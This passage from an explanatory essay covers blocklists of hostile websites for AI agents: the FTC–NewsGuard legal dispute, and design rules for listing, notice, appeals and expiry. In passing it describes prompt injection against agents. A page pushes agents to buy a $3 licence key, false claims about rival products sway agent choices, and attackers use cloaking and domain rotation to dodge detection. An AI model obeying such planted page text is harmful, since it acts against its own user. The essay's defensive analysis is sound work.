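If competing AI companies agreed through an industry body that their agents would not open certain sites, a blocked shop could likewise call this a boycott. The companies would have a better defence than the advertisers, because a page that hijacks an agent can directly harm the agent's user. That defence would be much weaker if they had blocked a site because its articles were inaccurate.

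The companies could reduce the risk by exchanging evidence without agreeing on what to do about it. One company could report that a page contained a particular instruction at a particular time, and the others could decide separately whether to block it. They could also let users choose a list. The advertising settlements similarly still let agencies consider journalistic standards when an advertiser explicitly asks them to. Separate decisions would take longer, and some agents would keep opening a hostile page after others had stopped.

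### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC's investigation of advertising also led to a dispute over who may rate websites for accuracy. NewsGuard, a New York company, scores the reliability of more than 35,000 publishers. It sells subscriptions to a browser extension and licenses its ratings to other companies, some of which use them to decide where to advertise.

In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that NewsGuard had led advertising boycotts that might violate antitrust law. He became chairman in January 2025, and on 20 May that year the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records back to 2018, including its methods, lists and customer names.

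A second FTC action affected NewsGuard's sales. In June 2025 the agency approved the advertising company Omnicom's purchase of its rival IPG, on the condition that the merged company not make agreements that steer advertising according to publishers' political views. In September, after comments from Newsmax and others, it expanded its definition of political views to include those on "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics", both of which NewsGuard rates.

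In a lawsuit filed on 6 February 2026, NewsGuard (2026) called the merger condition a blacklist and said the demand for records was "designed to burden and bleed" the company. It says its criteria are public and apolitical, and that outlets of every political leaning have objected to low ratings. By January it had handed over more than 41,000 pages, and its legal costs had exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation.

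The FTC denies that it was punishing NewsGuard for its opinions. In March 2026, Ferguson argued in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the agency was investigating whether advertisers had used such lists to coordinate a boycott. The demand to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding, and other recipients, such as advertising agencies, had not published the same ratings. FTC staff had also narrowed the demand considerably. Ferguson added that NewsGuard had not identified any change in what it published because of the demand, and that the merger condition applied to every company offering such ratings.

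On 16 April the FTC withdrew the demand. The agency told the court that its settlement with the three advertising companies had "resolved the issues related to NewsGuard", according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. That statement fits poorly with Ferguson's argument that the same condition in the Omnicom order was not aimed at NewsGuard. NewsGuard replied that the settlement made matters worse by closing off more of its customers.

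Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. She left NewsGuard free to ask again. According to MediaPost's *FTC Media Matters Probe Likely Violates 1st Amendment, Judge Says*, another judge in Washington had blocked a similar FTC demand to the advocacy group Media Matters as probable retaliation, and the FTC has appealed.

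The latest reported step in NewsGuard's own case is a hearing before the federal appeals court in Washington on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, about what harm the company had suffered. He argued that the First Amendment "restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", as quoted in MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses To Block FTC Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

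Neither court has decided whether NewsGuard took part in a boycott or whether the FTC retaliated against it. The merger condition restricts what a large customer may do with NewsGuard's ratings, though it still lets NewsGuard publish them. A government that disliked a reputation list for agents could similarly pressure the AI companies that used it.

### Rules for a shared list

The history of email and browser lists suggests several rules for an operator, and most of them have a real cost.

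#### Published criteria, notice and an audit log

An operator should publish what earns a listing and give each entry a code for the reason, to avoid the ambiguity of MAPS's listings. The code should come from a fixed set and should not include the words of whoever made the report, because a rival could have written them and an agent might believe them. When Louck and colleagues tested thirteen more agents, a false sentence about a competing product succeeded in 50.7% of decisions.

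The best argument against publishing listing criteria is that doing so also helps attackers. If an operator announces that it lists a domain after three reports, an attacker can stop using each domain after two and return to it when the reports expire. RFC 6471 allows operators to withhold such details. An operator serving agents could show them to an outside auditor instead, but site owners would then have to trust the auditor.

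The operator should notify the listed party when the listing takes effect, using the contact address the site publishes, and should offer a public page where anyone can look up a domain. Notice can prompt an attacker to move to another domain, but it gives most attackers less new information than it gives honest owners. An attacker who earns $5 an hour from a site notices when the money stops, while an honest owner who never counted visits from agents may not notice the listing at all. Notice is more dangerous when the attacker is waiting for one valuable target, since no drop in income would reveal the listing.

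An audit log would record who added or removed each entry, when, and on what evidence. An auditor could use it to check whether a company listed its competitors or critics more often than similar sites. A full public log would expose the people who made reports and might include users' private data. The operator could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record immediately, so that it can't alter the record later, and show the record itself only to the auditor. A government may obtain even a private log, as NewsGuard's experience suggests, so the operator shouldn't keep personal details it doesn't need.

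#### Expiry and appeals

A first listing should expire quickly, and later ones should last longer if the attacks continue. Before a listing expires, the operator could revisit the page to check whether the hostile text is still there. An attacker can defeat that check by cloaking, which means showing the operator a clean page while serving the hostile text to agents, and so regain a useful domain.

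An appeal should be free, should not require an account with the operator, and should get an answer within the two days that Lewis and Sergeant recommend. A successful appeal should also prevent the same mistake from recurring, which Immich's appeal did not do.

Attackers can appeal too, and a language model can write a convincing appeal at almost no cost. If an operator received 1,000 appeals a day and a person spent ten minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 full-time people. "No questions asked" removal would avoid most of that work, but it would let every attacker be removed once without review. Where a mistaken removal could do serious harm, as with a site that steals passwords, the operator would need to pay for human review.

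#### Separate lists for security and accuracy

An operator should score hostile instructions and unreliable journalism separately, because a user may want protection from the first and still want to read the second. Separate lists would also make it harder for critics to portray a security measure as censorship, and for an operator to pass off an editorial judgement as security. The test for the security list could be whether content tries to make an agent act against its user's wishes, whatever the content's political position.

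The boundary between false information and attacks is not always clear. The page that told agents to buy a $3 licence key was both, since it presented false information as technical advice. The false claims in Louck and colleagues' paper contained no instructions, so a list limited to hostile instructions would miss them. The operator would have to accept these gaps or judge whether statements are true, which the separation was meant to avoid.

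#### Closing down safely

An operator that shuts down its list should follow the advice in RFC 6471 to give notice, stop answering queries and keep the domain. Companies that use the list should decide in advance what their agents will do without it, because an empty blocklist admits every site and an empty allowlist admits none.

An operator that goes bankrupt or comes under attack may be unable to do any of this, as Osirusoft's collapse showed. A second organization could hold a recent copy of the list and enough money to keep the domain registered for several years. The AI companies would have to pay for this while the list still seemed to work well.
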